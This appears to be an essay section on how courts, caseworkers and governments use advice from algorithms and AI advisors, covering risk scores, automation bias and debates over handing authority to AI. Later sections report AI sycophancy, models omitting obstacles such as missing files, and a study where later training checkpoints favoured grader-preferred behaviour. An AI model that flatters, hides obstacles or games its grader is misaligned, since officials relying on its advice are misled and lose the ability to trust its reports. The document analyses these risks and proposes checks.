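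They could also try to correct for past mistakes by assuming that everything will happen sooner than forecasters say. Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to take until the end of 2026 to manage three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, and it did so in April. But nobody knows how much earlier to make the forecasts. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath was far too slow, yet he thinks his median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for AI companies by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic. The correction would also make forecasts worse if the trend slowed.

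A government can tie some decisions to measured AI progress instead of a date. In 2025 Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it came close more than three years early. A regulator who had relied on that forecast to schedule new safety rules for 2030 would have been late, but could have avoided this by tying the rules to the score. Bommasani and colleagues similarly propose agreeing in advance which evidence triggers which policy. The government would still have to choose a measure that rises with the danger, and pass the law before anyone knows when it will apply.

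## How people and institutions use advice from machines

Officials took advice from machines long before chatbots existed. Kentucky has used algorithms since 1976 to assess the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Courts are a good place to study such advice because they record both the recommendation and the decision, and later arrests give some idea of how the decision turned out.

### Virginia's risk scores

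In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The state recommended a sentence without jail or prison for those who scored below a cutoff, but judges could ignore the recommendation. Researchers have had high hopes for such tools. One simulation of pretrial detention suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people.

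*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just below a risk-score cutoff with those just above it. The two groups were about equally risky, but those below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores therefore affected decisions, but judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to keep someone out of jail. The overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders stayed the same, there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

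Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so the algorithm gave them higher scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. The next table shows how the scores changed the treatment of young defendants relative to older ones, and how they would have changed it if judges had always followed the recommendations.

| | What happened | If judges had always complied |
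|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

In the 2024 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict compliance with the score would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences. If sentencing is only meant to prevent crime, the judges made things worse by overruling the score. But if young people deserve less punishment, the judges never wanted some of the gain that researchers expected.

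The scores also predicted reoffending poorly. Even the algorithm the researchers built to try to improve on them explained less than 3% of the variation. A more accurate algorithm would be more useful, but it would not determine how much leniency a 19-year-old should get.

### Advice as cover

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not require money bail, a sum that a defendant must pay to leave jail before trial, if the defendant's risk was low or moderate. Judges could already see each defendant's risk level. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges’ decisions about bail* reports that the highest possible score was 24 and that scores up to 13 counted as low or moderate. The calculation did not change, so any effect of the recommendation itself could not come from better predictions.

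Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50% under a new policy. The policy obliged judges to use the risk levels, which some had not done before. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised leniency by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, even though judges could see without a score that these people were low-risk.

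Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. Suppose a judge rates the harm of detaining someone at 2, and the harm to herself of releasing someone who then commits a crime at 10. She will release anyone whose risk of committing a crime is below 20%. If the recommendation removes a third of the blame, the harm to herself falls to about 6.7, and she will release anyone whose risk is below 30%. She will now release a defendant with a 25% risk, although she has learned nothing new about him.

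This is some of the best evidence for Shulman's idea that officials would act differently if they could point to an advisor. But judges may have treated the recommendation as an instruction, so it is not proof. The recommendations also did not help all defendants equally. In earlier slides, Albright reported that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk.

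Stevenson and Doleac suspected a similar effect in Virginia. The state had designed its risk score for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for the riskiest, but sentences fell on average. Judges had told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than locking up someone who would not have reoffended, and a low score may have let them give shorter sentences with less fear of blame. But officials who follow bad advice can blame the advisor just as easily as those who follow good advice.

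### Trials with language models

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. Also in 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave forecasters an assistant based on GPT-4, and their accuracy improved by about a quarter. An assistant instructed to be overconfident helped too. The models in these studies are long out of date, but the way people use advice probably changes more slowly.

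*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of outdated models by inventing the chatbot's answers. In mid-2025 the researchers gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities 45 difficult questions about who qualifies for food assistance. Some caseworkers saw no chatbot suggestions, and the rest saw suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made right or wrong.

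| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Caseworkers with the best chatbots could have scored at least 96% by accepting every suggestion, so they got only a little over half of the possible gain in accuracy. On the hardest questions, a perfect chatbot raised accuracy from 22% to 65%. Caseworkers also accepted bad advice, and on the easiest questions a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. The researchers had asked them not to look anything up, which made it harder to tell good suggestions from bad. Caseworkers helping a real client could check a rule if they had time.

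A real chatbot for the same kind of work answered about 85% of these questions correctly. According to the Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, caseworkers also tried the chatbot in a 14-week pilot and tended to use it less over time.

Advice is easier to check when it comes with its evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool developed with judges and court attorneys for cases that a court decides without hearing from the defendant. For each legal requirement, the tool gives a recommendation and quotes the passages in the court papers that support it. Reviewers who used it were 6% more accurate on the average requirement. On requirements that involved searching many documents, the tool cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

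The largest trial with officials took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and had 2.26 million pending cases at the end of 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 judges in 118 courts to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches Pakistani laws and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The third received only the general course.

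The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that access alone did little. Judges who received the specific training used the tool about four times as much as those who took the general course, and districts with a moderate share of trained judges resolved 6.3% more cases. As in the US cities that dropped their own successful messages, having something useful was not enough to make it part of the work.

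It is harder to tell whether the judges made better decisions. Appeals fell slightly, and an AI system that compared pairs of rulings chose those of trained judges 59% of the time, against 42% for the control group. But losing parties appeal for many reasons, and an AI grader may favor prose that another AI has edited. In *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), Zeleznikow, an outside expert, says the tool helped judges get through more cases, but it is unclear whether the quality of justice improved.

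All of these people were applying existing rules. There is much less evidence about how AI advice affects the ministers and legislators who make the rules. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) is a registered trial that will give Sri Lankan officials an AI system for searching government documents and evaluations of past programmes. According to its registration, the effect of such systems on the use of evidence in policymaking is untested. The trial is due to end in January 2028.

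### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its advice even when it is reliable. The caseworkers in Gosciak's study showed signs of both.

Effort seems to affect whether people correct a machine's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A busy official is in much the same position, since overruling a recommendation may require a written explanation, while approving it takes one click.

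Professionals may be less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, than people doing unfamiliar tasks. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of those nine studies used paid online workers for tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent.

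In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify a military target, showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They had learned about AI in their studies, but they also differed from the public in other ways, so the training may not explain the lower bias.

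Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds for AI advisors, improving them will make their mistakes rarer but harder to catch.

People seem willing to move a long way towards a machine's estimate. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts about a municipal task, saw recommendations from two AI systems, and then forecast again. They gave about a third of the weight to their own first answer and the rest to the machines. Brazilian officials who read an evaluation of a childhood programme moved only about a third of the way towards its result. But the officials were revising beliefs about a real policy, so they had more reason to care about their initial views than the participants did.

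### What senior British officials want first

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied what would make senior officials willing to rely on intelligence that analysts had produced with AI (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, 2024). The researchers interviewed people across the intelligence agencies and other departments, and ran an exercise in which senior officials responded to such intelligence in a simulated crisis.

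The officials wanted strong assurance that a system was accurate and secure. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They were also more willing to believe its findings if a source that did not use AI agreed. Many thought decision-makers would need a basic understanding of AI before basing an important decision on it.

Distrust of AI's explanations is reasonable, but it makes AI advice harder to use in technology policy, which depends on judging what effects a new law would have. Asking for corroboration is also reasonable, although it reduces the speed that makes AI advice attractive.

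Hughes and colleagues recommend a formal accreditation programme for AI systems, training for decision-makers, and short expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings. They also want the main report to be readable by anyone, with technical details available on request. Accreditors would have to start again with each new model. The study dates from 2023 and early 2024, and officials may have become more trusting since then. It recorded what officials said they needed, which may differ from what would persuade them when the advice was unwelcome.

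### How AI advice can go wrong

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured it in an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of choice. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. Even so, talking to the chatbot brought people's choices closer together on average.

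That is reassuring about extremism, but people can also converge on a bad choice. Sycophancy would be especially harmful for the ministry that licenses technologies, because only a warning changes its decision. Suppose an advisor that is right 80% of the time changes half of its "harmful" verdicts to "safe" to please the minister. Its value to the ministry falls by half, from 34 to 17, but its accuracy falls only to 75%, so a test of overall accuracy would barely detect the problem.

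Officials could reduce the risk that a machine's advice favours their existing plans by asking for it before they reveal those plans, or by asking for the best case against them. The first method works only if the machine has no other information about what they prefer. Ministers usually announce their preferences, so a machine with access to the news will have that information.

Advice can also mislead by leaving things out. Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, notes that this can happen whenever an official asks a chatbot to summarise a policy area. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that, in two tests, its new GPT-6.2 models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than an earlier model did. An official who received an assessment of a pesticide would want to know if the advisor couldn't open the main safety study.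 OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding tool substantially reduced these omissions. This is direct evidence for a remedy, but it comes from software work and from the company that sells the models.

The way developers train models may encourage both problems. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of one OpenAI model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader favored. Such a model might give honest advice only when it expected a grader to reward honesty. A government could respond by scoring advisors on eventual outcomes instead of on how convincing their reports seemed. This would work for short-term forecasts, but someone would still have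 to judge long-term advice by the report itself.

Another danger is that many governments will rely on the same model. Suppose ten countries each ask an advisor whether a harmful technology is safe, and each advisor has an 80% chance of being right. If the advisors' errors are independent, the chance that all ten countries miss the danger is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and it gives them the same answer, the chance is one in five. The average number of mistaken countries is two either way, but when the shared model is wrong, none of the ten can warn the others.

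Using models from different companies would help only if they made different mistakes. The record of forecasts about AI progress is discouraging, because human and AI forecasters both underestimated it. A government could test several models on past questions and choose the set whose errors overlap least, even if one was slightly less accurate than the rest.

AI companies also have an interest in advice about AI regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published remarkably similar proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI objected that regulation should never come from industry, just as a player should not referee a match. Leahy was talking about companies, but a model that favours its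 developer, as in Shulman's example of ChatGPT and OpenAI, would pose the same problem less visibly.

A government could test whether a model favours its own developer by asking it about the same rule twice, once as a burden on that developer and once as a burden on a rival. Different answers would reveal favouritism. But neither this test nor a comparison of rival companies' models would detect a bias in favour of AI companies in general. To detect that, the government would need a machine advisor supplied by someone with no stake in the industry, or human experts who could challenge the machine's advice.

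### How far advice should bind

Albright describes arrangements that range from giving a judge no algorithm, to giving her a prediction, to adding a recommendation, to having a rule decide the case for her. People who want to move closer to letting a rule decide can cite Virginia, where judges' discretion eliminated much of the expected gain.

There is also an arithmetical argument for limiting discretion. Suppose an official reviews an advisor's recommendations, catches 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overrules 6% of the right ones. Out of 100 recommendations:

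| Right before review | Mistakes caught | Mistakes added | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 4.8 | 87.2 |
| 91 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 90.9 |
| 95 | 3 | 5.7 | 92.3 |

The official improves the decisions of a mediocre advisor and worsens those of an excellent one. But the table counts all mistakes equally. In the last row, the review is still worthwhile if the mistakes she catches are about twice as harmful as those she adds. Reviewers who look mainly for disasters might meet that condition.

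In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about how much authority people should give AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and often should, give authority to superintelligent AI, systems far more capable than people. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that once the machines are clearly safer, insisting on human drivers causes avoidable deaths. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about giving AI "life-critical" decisions, though Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

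Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reported that he called handing governance to AI a terrible idea but had mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control for commercial and political advantage. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) argued that Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements still pointed towards a handover.

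A few days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted AI developers to agree on these limits and to require safeguards before each increase. All of these companies sell AI to a nervous public, so their leaders have reason to say they support human control whatever they believe.

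Some people expect a handover to AI without wanting one. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, said in a lecture that people in the industry agree on a handover because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who also thought a handover was inevitable but said it was not the outcome he preferred.

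Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful, but many official decisions involve both. Estimating whether a young offender will commit another crime is a task, but whether youth deserves mercy is a question for judges and legislators. A binding score in Virginia would have settled the question of mercy as a side effect of predicting reoffending.

A government could accept an advisor's probability while setting the threshold for action itself. For example, a licensing ministry could promise to refuse any technology that the advisor thinks is more than one-third likely to be harmful. Citizens could then argue about the threshold and vote for someone who would change it. This would work much better for routine decisions, where the advisor can build up a track record, than for a unique decision about advanced AI.

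Deference to machines can also grow without anyone choosing it. In about a fifth of their requests, the Pakistani judges asked JudgeGPT to do something close to judging, such as evaluating a decision or drafting the reasoning for one. Training made such requests less common, but the judges kept formal authority over every decision with or without training.

### If the obstacle is political

A sceptic would say that the quality of advice is the wrong thing to focus on, because governments often ignore good advice they already have. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) draws on experience inside the British government to describe ministers who arrive with fixed views that nobody in the room has the standing or incentive to correct. More than once, Gilbert watched four men from the same school make policy overnight in Downing Street over pizza and beer.

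One of Gilbert's examples is a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service in 2014. The Ministry of Justice handed much of the work to private companies and paid them partly according to how many offenders did not reoffend. But figures on reoffending take two years to arrive, and nobody could tell which company was responsible for them. Probation staff objected, and the ministry went ahead without a pilot. The number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million. An AI advisor could have pointed out the same flaw, but the ministry had already heard objections from people who knew the work.

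People who are more hopeful about AI can reply that a machine can raise an objection that a junior official would keep to herself. They can also cite Shulman's argument that cheap, public advice would make ministers answer for ignoring it. The Kentucky results support part of this reply, because they suggest that advice can change decisions by changing who gets the blame.

Kentucky's recommendation made it safer for judges to act, whereas a minister who has already announced a reform needs cover for abandoning it. The embarrassment of reversing course may outweigh any protection the advice provides. Kentucky's judges also did not choose their advisor, because a new state policy introduced the recommendation. A minister who does not want to hear objections is unlikely to set up an advisor whose warnings are public, so the pressure to do so would probably have to come from a legislature, a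 court or the voters.
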